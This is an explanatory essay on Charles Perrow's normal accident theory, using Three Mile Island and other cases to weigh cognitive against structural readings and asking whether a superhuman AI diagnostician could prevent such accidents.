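# Cognitive and structural readings of normal accident theory, and what superhuman AI diagnosis could change

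## Perrow's theory of system accidents

Normal accident theory, from the sociology of organizations, explains why some hazardous technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them with good equipment. The American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that when a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways and trouble spreads quickly between them, several small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that the safeguards cannot stop. Nuclear power plants were his leading example, and he also included chemical plants, aircraft and space missions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, name the theory as one of two prominent sociological schools on organizations and safety. The other, high reliability theory, holds that well-run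 organizations can operate hazardous systems for long periods almost without accidents.

Much of Perrow's evidence concerns people who could not work out what was happening in their own plant. AI systems may eventually be able to work this out faster and more accurately than any human team. If they do, it is an open question whether the accidents he called inevitable would remain so.

### How a sociologist came to study a reactor

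According to a profile in IEEE Spectrum, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated in March 1979. The President's Commission investigating the accident asked for his help, and he wrote a paper for it on the organizational side of the event. Investigators at the time usually blamed accidents on a faulty machine or a careless operator. The Commission's own report mostly did the same. It blamed nearly everyone, and the operators most of all. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, argued that one valve had failed and that the operators had then not followed the correct procedures.

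Perrow read the same record and disagreed. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that nobody could have prevented the accident and that others like it would follow, even in the best plants. His 1984 book extended the argument to other industries.

### The accident of 28 March 1979

A reactor of this type has two separate water circuits. The primary circuit carries heat out of the core in water under high pressure, and the secondary circuit uses that heat to make the steam that drives the turbine. An Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's sequence of events. The secondary circuit's pumps stopped, probably because a leak of perhaps a cup of water had triggered a false control signal. Emergency feedwater pumps started, as they should, but two valves that maintenance staff had left closed two days before blocked the flow. A repair tag hid one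 of the indicator lights, and nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes.

Nothing was carrying the heat away, so pressure rose in the primary circuit and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, and radioactive cooling water drained out through it for 140 minutes. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light on the control panel showed that the command to close had been sent, but not the valve's actual position. All of these failures were present within the first thirteen seconds of the accident, long before anyone noticed the closed feedwater valves or the open relief valve. The reactor had shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel gives off heat for days after the chain reaction stops.

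Emergency pumps began forcing cold water into the core, a function known as high-pressure injection. But the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to protect the pipes from shocks, was filling with water, and the operators had been trained to prevent this. They cut back the injection, so the core was losing water through the valve and the pumps were not replacing enough of it. Some two hours in, a newcomer to the control room saw what was wrong, but over half the core melted.

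In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of the four had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any one of them if it had happened by itself.

### The terms

Perrow calls an accident a system accident, or a normal accident, when several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated and the interaction does the damage. In a component failure accident, one failure leads to others along a path that people expect and understand. His usual example is a dam collapse, which may be impossible to stop once it begins but isn't puzzling. In either kind of accident, the failures can be trivial, and they can start in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings.

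Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or hidden ways. Perrow illustrates this with a morning on which someone misses a job interview. A glass coffee pot cracks on the stove, and making fresh coffee takes time. In the rush, the applicant locks the house and car keys inside. A friend has borrowed the spare key, the neighbour's car has a broken generator, and a bus strike means every taxi is taken. Each mishap had a backup, and nobody would have listed the coffee pot and the loaned key as parts of one system. Perrow (1999), in the later edition of *Normal Accidents*, attributes the missed interview to the way these things became linked that morning, rather than to any one of them.

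The opposite of a complex interaction is a linear one, which is expected and familiar, or at least visible. A crane operator who sees the cable fail above a boiler knows what will happen next, even though no production plan includes it. Perrow treats the difference between systems as a matter of degree. Most interactions are linear even in a nuclear plant, and complex ones are few everywhere, but the plant has more of them than an assembly line does, partly because its parts sit close together and some of its instruments measure things only indirectly.

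The other property is tight coupling, which means there is little slack or time between a disturbance in one part and its effects on others. SINTEF's *organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute, gives just-in-time production as an example. A factory that keeps no stock of parts saves money but stops when one delivery fails, while a factory with a full storeroom can keep running. Reactors also vary in how tightly they are coupled. Perrow reports that the steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while the equivalent took fifteen or thirty minutes in boiling water reactors from other firms.

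In a tightly coupled system, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, there is usually only one way to reach the goal, and operators can't pause the process to think. Designers therefore have to build in the means of recovery beforehand, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled system. Improvisation is sometimes possible in tightly coupled systems too. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One soon broke down, but the other ran for days.

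A system accident requires both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled: if a teacher falls ill, someone else takes the class, and a bad decision can usually wait or be reversed. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are linear. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry on *Normal Accidents*, failures that interact unexpectedly do not amount to a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

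### What "normal" means

Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because, given the characteristics of the system, some unexpected interaction of failures is bound to happen eventually. He does not mean that they happen often, though many people who know only the book's title have taken it that way. He compares them to death, which is normal for all of us although each of us dies only once.

Perrow was less consistent about how rare system accidents are. In 1981 he called them infrequent but far from rare. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island, and he expected about sixteen more within five years. That forecast is hard to check because it counts accidents and near accidents together. By 2001 he described system accidents as rare, and he could point to several at nuclear plants other than Three Mile Island, all of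 them close calls.

Perrow also defined system accidents more narrowly than many people who borrow the term. *Accidents, Normal* discusses four famous disasters that followed his book, the gas release at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the explosion at Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He says none of them was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and all four were clearly avoidable. In the purest case of a system accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Component failure accidents are vastly more common, and he attributes their persistence in dangerous industries largely to production pressure, investigations that protect whoever commissions them, and owners who shift risk onto the public. His theory of inevitable accidents therefore covers only a small share of actual catastrophes, and a better diagnostician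 could also work on the many accidents it doesn't cover.

"Inevitable" also applies only to the system as it stands, and systems change. On Perrow's account, better organization and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Most systems that began in the dangerous class have since left it. Perrow allowed in 2001 that nuclear plants might do so in time, and he later told IEEE Spectrum that they could be made safer than he had once thought. He advised sharply scaling back or abandoning systems that cannot be redesigned and have an extreme potential for catastrophe.

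### Two claims, and whether one supports the other

In the 1981 article, Perrow writes that normal accidents "cannot be prevented" and are "incomprehensible when they occur". They cannot be prevented, he says, because it is not feasible to train, design or build so as to anticipate every eventuality in a complex, tightly coupled system. Once an accident begins, operators who do not understand it assume that something familiar is happening and act on that assumption, so the accident is partly beyond their control and their intervention often makes no difference.

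Going by the order of Perrow's sentences, the claim that nobody can prevent system accidents does not depend on the claim that nobody understands them while they happen. He argues that they can't be prevented because they can't be foreseen, and an operator who understood everything from the first minute would not change that.

Yet Three Mile Island makes the separation hard to maintain. The four failures interacted within thirteen seconds, but the damage to the core took hours. If someone had realized in the third minute that the relief valve was open and had shut off the leak, the core would probably have survived, even though nobody had foreseen the interaction. Most people would then say that the accident had been prevented, or at least that no accident serious enough for a presidential commission had happened. Operators can sometimes stop an event that nobody could have foreseen, but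 to do so they need the understanding that Perrow says is missing.

His text therefore supports two readings. On the cognitive reading, system accidents happen because people understand the system too little or too slowly, and better understanding would prevent many of them. On the structural reading, they result from the system's own properties, whoever runs it. Perrow uses neither label, but he remarked in 2001 that his theory had touched on cognitive limits without developing them as far as the structural side, which suggests he saw both in it.

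### Diagnosing, anticipating and acting

"Better understanding" covers three abilities that an AI might have to very different degrees. Another of Perrow's cases, the accident of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, helps to distinguish them. Travelling up the Mississippi, the ship grazed a submerged wreck that some charts had in the wrong place and that lay closer to the surface than any of them indicated. The wreck cut a gash just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas that a spark ignited.

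Diagnosis is working out, during an accident, what has failed and what state the system is in. At Three Mile Island, this meant inferring from the instruments that the relief valve was open, even though its indicator light seemed to show that it was closed. Superhuman diagnosis would be faster and more accurate than any human team's given the same evidence, but the evidence would still limit it. The tanker's crew felt a very slight jar. They had no way of knowing that the impact had opened a tank, and several minutes passed before they could tell that the engine room was on fire. A more intelligent observer would not have learned much from the jar either. Better diagnosis would have helped later in the same accident, when trained firefighters opened a door, met a series of explosions, concluded that there was explosive gas behind it and gave up on that part of the ship. The explosions came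 from three small, nearly empty gas tanks that someone had stored just inside the door.

Anticipation means finding a dangerous combination of failures, during design or operation, before it occurs. For the tanker, someone would have had to connect an error on a chart, the season's low water, the position of one tank and the packing around one shaft. SINTEF explains that a standard risk analysis takes one component at a time, but combinations of three or four failures far outnumber components. Operators testified that Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves give a thousand single failures to examine, about 166 million sets of three and about 41 billion sets of four, not counting pumps, procedures or people. A machine could get through far more of that list than a team of engineers could. But it would still be working from a list, and nobody had listed the route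 by which the oil reached the engine room.

Perrow defines a system accident as one that nobody anticipated, so the definition excludes any combination of failures that an AI finds in advance. This makes it trivially true that no one anticipates system accidents. The substantive claim is that some dangerous combinations will always remain, however good the search becomes.

Acting in time means carrying out the right response before the damage is done. It requires authority, working equipment and enough time. Knowing the right response doesn't provide any of these. Steam generators can boil dry in two or three minutes, so a correct diagnosis after four minutes is too late to keep water in them. Equipment problems can prevent a response even when there is enough time. Three Mile Island had a backup system for cooling the reactor by returning liquid from an adjoining building. The staff knew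 it was there and what it was for, but left it off because they expected it to leak.

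## The cognitive reading: operators and designers understand too little

Perrow's definition of a complex interaction is the best textual support for the cognitive reading, because it refers to what people can understand. Dulac and colleagues restate the definition almost word for word, as unplanned interactions between components that lead to sequences of events that are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Whether an event is visible or comprehensible depends on who is observing it. An interaction that everyone in the control room could see and understand at once would therefore count as linear, even if it was unplanned.

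Perrow writes on page 9 of *Normal Accidents* that the interactions in a normal accident are generally "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". He adds "not always", so an accident could qualify even if the operators understood it. Usually, though, operators are confused for a time, and much of the damage depends on how long, because operators who understand sooner have longer to act.

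Perrow gives two reasons for the confusion. People can't see some of the interactions, and they see others but don't believe them. A better reasoner could overcome disbelief using evidence already on the panel, but detecting an interaction that no instrument registers would require another instrument.

Designers can lack understanding too. Perrow contrasts assembly work with processes that transform materials, such as those in chemical plants, where he says (page 10) we "generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". One of his cases is a petrochemical plant with a reformer, a fired unit that heats gas to make it react. The start-up procedure required operators to lower the fuel pressure, on the assumption that the temperature of the gas leaving the unit would respond directly. Over part of the range, surplus fuel instead passed unburned into a later section and left that temperature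 unchanged, so an operator who watched only that temperature could easily misjudge how far to turn the fuel down. An engineer at the plant later wrote that the accident would not have happened if the staff had known then what they had learned since. He also feared that the knowledge would fade as people left.

The same engineer went on to say that a system so complex that it needs "superhuman operators" should be modified instead. Superhuman operators were not an option in his day. When he presented the paper, someone in the discussion doubted that anybody was sophisticated enough to run such a plant safely.

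The cognitive reading differs from the old habit of blaming operators, which Perrow rejected. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Blaming the operators implies that competent people would have understood the event, but Perrow reports in his 1981 article that even the manufacturer's experts at the site found it mysterious. In its strongest form, the cognitive reading concerns the limits of capable, well-trained people, so someone can hold it while thinking that the crew at Three Mile Island did nothing unreasonable.

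Others have defined Perrow's terms cognitively, sometimes without noticing what this implies. AHRQ (2019), the US government's agency for healthcare quality, takes his complexity to mean that no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. If that were all complexity meant, a team or a machine that could foresee the consequences would make the system less complex. Yet AHRQ also describes a major accident as becoming more probable over time, whatever people do to increase safety.

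### How a wrong picture forms

Perrow uses the term "noncollision course collisions" for shipping accidents in which two ships about to pass each other safely at night turn and collide. He finds that the mariners usually had quite reasonable explanations for what they did. A few small failures had led them to construct "quite erroneous worlds in their minds", and their steering would have been correct if those worlds had been real.

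At Three Mile Island, such a picture began to form when the operators relied on an indirect signal, the misleading indicator light, and drew the ordinary conclusion that the relief valve had closed. Perrow describes this kind of early guess as choosing a context for the problem, such as assuming that a certain reading can only come from a small pipe break in the secondary circuit. He says people make this choice almost without effort, before they have consciously decided anything. The decisions that follow can be perfectly rational and still be wrong.

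The water level in the pressurizer then rose even though the circuit was losing water. Falling pressure had let water elsewhere in the circuit boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. To anyone who believed the valve was shut, the rising level suggested that the circuit held too much water. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead operators in this way. Perrow calls the indications "correct, but misleading". The gauge measured the level accurately, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

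By then, many alarms didn't fit. Perrow observes that operators who think they know what set off an alarm tend to reinterpret it as insignificant, while those who have no idea may suspect the alarm itself. They are often right, because dials give faulty readings and circuit breakers trip for no good reason even on ordinary days, and alarms always outnumber accidents. Finally, the operators took the wrong action when they cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do.

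It can be sensible to discount one alarm but a mistake to discount several that sound together. Suppose that a dangerous leak occurs on one shift in a thousand, that a leak always sets off a certain alarm, and that the alarm also sounds falsely on one shift in ten. When it sounds, the chance of a leak is only about 1%, so an operator who ignores it will nearly always be right. But if there are three such alarms and all of them sound together, the chance is about 50%, and with four it is about 91%. A diagnostician that weighed the alarms together would reach these figures, while an operator who explained them away one at a time would not. The figures assume that false alarms occur independently, but one electrical fault can set off four alarms at once, and in a complex system people may not know which alarms share a cause.

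Good independent evidence can greatly shorten the confusion. In a case from *Normal Accidents*, a faulty 46-cent chip made NORAD, the American command that watches for missile attacks, send its command posts reports of missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD knew the alarm was false because neither its satellites nor its radars had picked up a launch, and when the same alarm came back three days later, staff again dismissed it in under three minutes. They could rule out an attack without knowing about the chip, which engineers found only later, because they had separate instruments for detecting one. NORAD then installed monitors showing what it was actually sending out. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked this kind of instrument for their valve.

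### Sagan and bounded rationality

The American political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He thought Perrow's theory needed more emphasis on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information, attention and computing power. Perrow accepted this in a 2001 article. Risky systems face a lot of internal and external uncertainty, so these limits affect them more than they affect other organizations.

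Perrow also follows Sagan in applying the idea to whole organizations. He draws on the "garbage can" model of James March and Johan Olsen, in which people come and go, timing is difficult, and problems are matched with solutions almost at random. For example, one shift may know about a fault and another may know the remedy, but the two shifts never meet. Sagan looked for cases where this disorder produces failures that interact in nearly incomprehensible ways.

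Perrow describes Sagan as having added one more reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, although tracing accidents to limits on thought might seem to settle the matter in favour of the cognitive reading. Perrow's conclusion follows if those limits are permanent, and there was little reason to doubt that they were while only people ran these systems. The case is less clear for a machine, which could have far more attention and computing power than a control room crew, but not necessarily more information, because it would depend on the same sensors, logs and reports.

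Sagan's other addition concerns group interests rather than understanding. Groups within the nuclear forces had interests of their own, which made training ineffective, kept the organizations from learning from accidents, and sometimes led them to draw counterproductive lessons. Production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety. Better reasoning would help little where people have a motive to ignore its results. In the same article, Perrow regretted that he had developed cognitive limits less than "the structural aspects". He treats the two additions together, but only bounded rationality supports the cognitive reading.

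### Systems that their operators cannot see into

The psychologist James Reason reached a related view from studying human error. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argues that the layers of protection engineers add to hazardous plants make the system "opaque to those who control it". Because of these layers, single failures now rarely cause disasters. But operators are further from the process and spend most of their time checking that automatic equipment is keeping within its limits, so a fault can remain hidden behind a working defence for a long time.

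Reason calls such faults latent failures, meaning decisions or omissions, often by designers, managers or maintenance staff, whose effects lie dormant until something local sets them off. The closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island fit this description. He compares latent failures to germs that a body carries without being ill, and he expects complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems to carry more of them. As evidence he cites an American nuclear industry analysis of 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes, 52% of them in human performance and 33% in design, and he estimates that operators initiated only about 8% of the total.

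Reason thinks it "virtually impossible" to foresee all the local triggers of an accident, but he thinks people can find latent failures in advance if they have enough access to the system and enough knowledge of it. A diagnostician would then only have to keep finding and removing latent failures, not predict a whole accident, and a machine that read every maintenance record and valve position could do this continuously. Reason admits that his theory would be in trouble if people could recognize latent failures only after an accident, as often happens. His examples also fall largely outside Perrow's category, since they include Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl, which Perrow classed as avoidable blunders. Finding one latent failure is also not always enough. The crew at Three Mile Island discovered the closed valves after eight minutes, but water kept draining through the relief valve and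 the core was still badly damaged.

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel went further and replaced Perrow's complexity with ease of understanding. He calls a system tractable if people know the principles by which it works and can describe it in reasonably few details before it changes. A system is intractable if people know its principles only in part, or if it has changed by the time they finish describing it. An assembly line is fairly tractable, while a hospital emergency department is not. On this scheme, a system's danger depends partly on how fast someone can describe it, so a machine that kept an accurate description up to date could make some intractable systems tractable. It would help less where the underlying principles are unknown, as they partly were at the reformer.

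Karl Weick, an American organizational psychologist, is the writer most associated with sensemaking, the process by which people decide what kind of situation they are in and act on that judgment. Perrow credits him and the political scientist Robert Jervis with the idea that people must sometimes believe something before they can see it. An operator who has no idea that steam can push water into the pressurizer will not see this in the gauge readings.

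Scott Snook built on Weick's work in a study of a shootdown over northern Iraq, which *Accidents, Normal* describes with admiration. Two American fighters destroyed two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. Visibility was good, and the helicopters were keeping to a route that was known in advance. The enemy had not been active there for twelve months. Before firing, the fighter pilots had tried to call the helicopters by radio and had flown past for a closer look. The pilots still failed to recognize them. Perrow attributes the accident to many small mistakes, faulty mental models, and substantial mismatches between organizations and the larger dynamics of the system, and says a full explanation must cover the individual, the group and the system. A machine that recognized the helicopters would presumably have prevented the shootdown, but Snook's account gives many reasons besides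 poor perception why the pilots were in a position to make that mistake.

In Perrow's working definition, an expert solves a problem faster and better than other people but runs a higher risk of "posing the wrong problem", because experts redefine problems to suit their methods. A superhuman diagnostician could have the same weakness. If it excels at matching symptoms to known faults, it could settle on the wrong context very quickly and with great confidence. Under the cognitive reading, preventing accidents would also require it to notice when none of its contexts fits.

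### Leveson and the limits of designers

The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the lack of understanding arises mainly in design. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's basic point about complexity. A complex system has more possible interactions than engineers can "understand and manage intellectually", so it is more likely to contain undetected design errors and is harder for operators to manage in a crisis.

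One of their cases is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as expected. The software engineers had been led to believe that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while it was still in the air. Diagnosis in the ordinary sense could not have helped during the descent, because every component worked as specified and no operator was in a position to find a fault. Someone had to notice beforehand that the behaviour of the legs conflicted with the assumptions in the software. Each fact was available separately, so this is the sort of error that a reader with unlimited patience might catch.

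The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge involved a similar gap between people. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen showed that the people who made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the schedule did not know how their choices would combine, though each choice could be reasonable for the person making it. Perrow describes a version of this problem inside a single plant. In *Accidents, Normal*, he says that only the top of the organization has a complete view of the system, while only the operators lower down can make sense of unexpected interactions between small failures. He saw no clear way for an organization to be both centralized and decentralized. The dilemma is partly about knowledge, and that part looks less permanent if one diagnostician can have both the overview and the detail. Who should then have the authority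 to act is a separate problem.

Leveson and her co-authors are more optimistic than Perrow. Dulac and colleagues call him "unnecessarily pessimistic" because they think he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or add interlocks that make a dangerous step physically impossible. They can prevent many accidents without predicting every one. A careful hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accidents, and a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

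Removing a hazard answers Perrow's claim that nobody can anticipate every combination of failures. An engineer who removes a toxic gas from a plant has dealt with every sequence of events that would have released it, including those nobody thought of. But this only partly supports the cognitive reading. Hazard analysis is a form of understanding, and a better analyst would do it better, but replacing the gas changes the system, and Perrow himself recommended redesign. Leveson's optimism therefore depends on engineers both understanding the plant and being willing to give up some efficiency.

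### Do organizations that understand more have fewer accidents?

High reliability theory seems the obvious place to test the cognitive reading. Its researchers studied organizations with long safety records, among them air traffic control, an electricity utility and two aircraft carriers, and many of the habits they found concern understanding. Weick and his colleagues list a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify interpretations and a sensitivity to operations. Reason describes one such habit in air traffic control. When a controller has unusually many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gather round in silence, look for danger and point to it. They add attention when the controller is running short of it, and leave when the load eases.

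Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, two of these researchers, wrote that people in such organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, near-complete understanding goes together with very few disasters, much as the cognitive reading would suggest. But Dulac and colleagues point out that a system people understand almost completely is not interactively complex by Perrow's definition. Air traffic control also has a good deal of slack, because controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the airspace into sectors that hardly affect one another. So we can't tell from these cases whether knowledge, simplicity or slack prevents accidents, or what training would achieve in a reactor.

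Training also fails in the organizations that train the most. Sagan compared normal accident theory and high reliability theory against accidents and near misses in the nuclear forces, and Perrow reports that he found high reliability theory inadequate. The carrier *Enterprise* ran aground, and the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Dulac and colleagues take these incidents as signs that combat conditions make a navy less reliable, although they could find no statistics comparing peace and war. NASA had skilled engineers and a great deal of data, but after two decades it still did not fully understand why foam broke away from the space shuttle's fuel tank. At Three Mile Island, training was part of the problem because the operators did what they had been trained to do.

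How much this counts against the cognitive reading depends on why the organizations failed. Some of the failures, such as the two decades of puzzlement over the foam, were failures to understand. They show that training does not produce enough understanding, which fits the cognitive reading because that reading is about the limits of trained people. Others, such as those arising from group interests in the nuclear forces, would persist however much diagnosis improved. Sagan's record is also ambiguous because, as Leveson and colleagues remark, the near misses he describes could show either how lucky the United States has been or how well its defences work. They add that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident.

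### What a better diagnostician should achieve

If the cognitive reading is right, a better diagnostician should make many system accidents avoidable, even in plants that stay as complex and tightly coupled as they are now. The gains should be largest where people misread evidence already on the panel, the damage took hours, and someone on the spot could have carried out the remedy. Three Mile Island seems to meet all three conditions, since a newcomer worked out the problem from much the same instruments the crew had misread for two hours. The gains should be smaller where no instrument registered the interaction, as on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, where the crew felt only a slight jar, and close to zero where the damage was complete within seconds.

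System accidents are so rare that the prediction is hard to check by counting them. It would be more practical to compare the small failures that plants have all the time. Suppose one of two otherwise identical plants had a much better diagnostician that worked only after something had gone wrong. Failures should combine in unexpected ways about equally often in both plants, but more of those combinations should end as minor incidents in the plant with the better diagnostician. If they caused serious damage just as often there, even when the staff had the right diagnosis and time to act on it, then lack of understanding was not what made the accidents inevitable.

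## The structural reading: nobody could foresee the interactions

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow says that the tendency of small failures to interact is "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator" (p. 4). An investigator could test every valve in a plant and interview everyone who works there without finding this tendency, because it depends on how the parts connect. A better crew would not change those connections. On the structural reading, this is why system accidents are inevitable, and confusion in the control room only makes them worse.

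The structural reading starts from Perrow's point on page 75 that nobody designed these interactions into the system or intended the parts to affect one another. Drawings show the pipes that engineers decided to include, but no drawing of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have shown the packing around a shaft as a route for oil, so someone who had studied every drawing could still have missed it. Even knowing about a danger doesn't always point to a remedy. Perrow doubts that a rule against storing empty gas tanks inside that door would have made the ship any safer, because nobody can say where the next fire will be.

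Safeguards can also add to the problem. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. Hagen concluded that these failures come from adding complexity to designs, which engineers often do to prevent them. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safety feature. It broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

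New procedures can go wrong in a similar way. After Three Mile Island, experts told operators to keep emergency water flowing in circumstances like those of the accident. Perrow reports that following these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and that the experts then went back to something closer to the old ones.

An AI that searched a plant for dangerous combinations would face the same difficulty. If it found one and engineers installed a safeguard, the safeguard could also fail and combine with other faults in new ways, so the AI would have to search the modified plant again. The difficulty is much smaller when engineers remove a part or a hazardous material instead of adding something.

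### Perrow's wording from 1981 to 2012

In 1981, Perrow wrote that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". He had not yet separated the two properties that make a system dangerous, and he used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as though they meant the same thing. He also allowed a normal accident to start from a single failure, if it led to events nobody had anticipated. He called such accidents inevitable partly for practical reasons. Preparing for every eventuality was "not feasible", and as plants grew larger and more complex, the number of possible disturbances would make protection "humanly impossible". Neither phrase rules out a designer with more than human abilities.

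The following year, Perrow wrote that the normal accident "cannot be prevented", in addition to being unforeseeable, incomprehensible and closed to knowledgeable intervention, as the sociologist John Downer reports in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). By writing "in addition to", Perrow again separates the accident's inevitability from people's failure to understand it.

The 1984 book defines interactive complexity and tight coupling separately and concludes that, in a system with both, unexpected interactions of failures "are inevitable". It is less consistent about whether anybody could foresee them. On page 4, the source of the trouble is "just something that never occurred to the designers", which leaves open whether it could have. On page 77, Perrow says that designers intended some complex interactions and then forgot them because they seldom happen. His example is a nuclear plant where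 workers occasionally need purified water inside the containment building, and he accepts that a designer could have foreseen this. An AI with a complete record of the design should not forget such interactions.

Perrow made his clearest structural statement in 1991. Downer quotes him as saying that the most original aspect of his analysis is its focus on "the properties of systems themselves" rather than on the errors of owners, designers and operators. Perrow described it as a first attempt at a structural analysis of risky systems, and he hoped to predict which systems would have normal accidents. So he thought people could foresee that a certain kind of system would have such accidents, but not how any one of them would unfold.

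In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow says that failures interact in ways that "could not be anticipated by designers, procedures, or training". He also notes there that many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. He found this reassuring and concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. Where many systems connect loosely, he thought people might get around a failure in ways no engineer had planned, so unforeseen connections can also help.

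Perrow's strongest and latest wording is in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), which refers to interactions that "no designer could have expected and no operator comprehend". By then he traced the difficulty of anticipating them to designs that put efficiency and speed first, which implies that interactions in other designs would be easier to foresee. He also recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he classed neither as a normal accident, so they can't count as evidence for this part of his theory.

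Over these three decades, Perrow never withdrew the claim that system accidents are inevitable, but he stated the reason for it more strongly, moving from "not feasible" in 1981 to impossible for any designer by 2012. He does not ask in these passages whether a different kind of reasoner might do better than designers and operators. The claim that nobody at all could foresee these accidents needs a further argument, and Downer offers one.

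### Downer's argument from hindsight

Most researchers who study disasters look for warnings that people missed. The British sociologist Barry Turner found in the 1970s that unheeded warnings had preceded the disasters he examined, and he called these disasters failures of foresight. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, later argued that NASA lost the *Challenger* because it had gradually come to accept signs of danger as normal. Downer points out that this work assumes there was a warning that somebody could in principle have recognized in time. He thinks Perrow's theory implies that sometimes there was no such warning.

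Downer reasons from the fact that no plant runs without minor faults. Valves stick, fuses blow and tags cover indicator lights, and engineers design systems to tolerate all this. The failures that combine in a system accident are faults of the same sort, and before the accident nothing distinguishes them from the many others that never lead to one. Investigators can tell that a particular tag mattered only because they know what happened next. Downer concludes that normal accidents are impossible to predict "in principle as well as in practice", and that looking harder for signals would not help, because there are no signals to find.

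A second reason is probability. Any particular coincidence of small faults is so unlikely that engineers are right to ignore it, but a complex system has a vast number of possible coincidences. If there are a billion, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens that year is about 63%. Someone who knew this would have good reason to expect an accident but no idea which part to repair. Downer remarks that engineers could have prevented the exact sequence at Three Mile Island by building a near-perfect safety valve for ten million dollars, but they could not have built every component to that standard.

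Perrow had made a similar point about warnings in 1981. So many alarms were sounding at Three Mile Island that the operators had to turn some off. Afterwards, Babcock & Wilcox produced a log accurate to a tenth of a second, with the readings that had mattered picked out. Perrow says investigators can't conceive that there was no warning, so they search the wreckage until they find something that will pass for one. In this sense the warnings of a normal accident are "socially constructed".

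### From single failures to combinations

Downer shows that someone who examines faults one at a time will see nothing unusual. That doesn't mean nobody could see the danger in the combination. If two common medicines are each safe alone but dangerous together, a pharmacist who looks at only one has no reason to worry, but one who looks at both may recognize the problem at once.

So the argument needs a further premise. One of several candidates is that there are too many combinations for anyone to check. This is probably true of any human team, but it is a limit on searching, and some reasoners can search much further than others. Downer's remark about the ten-million-dollar valve has the same weakness, because it is about what engineers can afford, not what anyone can know.

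Another candidate is missing knowledge. The pharmacist recognizes the dangerous pair because someone has recorded what the two medicines do together, but nobody had recorded that oil could leak past the packing around the tanker's shaft. A reasoner could combine all the listed faults in every possible way without predicting that accident. Missing knowledge supports Downer much better than the number of combinations does, although an AI could fill some of the gaps by asking for inspections where parts sit close together.

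The difficulty may instead be that a good search would find too many dangerous combinations. An AI might identify ten thousand in one plant, each very unlikely, and be unable to tell which would occur. But the owners wouldn't need to know if one remedy covered many of them. For example, a reliable way to detect and close a stuck relief valve works whatever caused the valve to stick and whatever else has failed.

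This last point also affects Downer's claim that normal accidents do not repeat themselves. He writes that the exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island might never happen again, even if the same plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years. That may be true of the whole sequence, including the tag over the light. But in September 1977, a relief valve had also failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut back the emergency water when they saw the level in the pressurizer rising. The reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. Apart from the incidental details, much the same accident happened twice in eighteen months. People who want to prevent accidents can usually work at this more general level.

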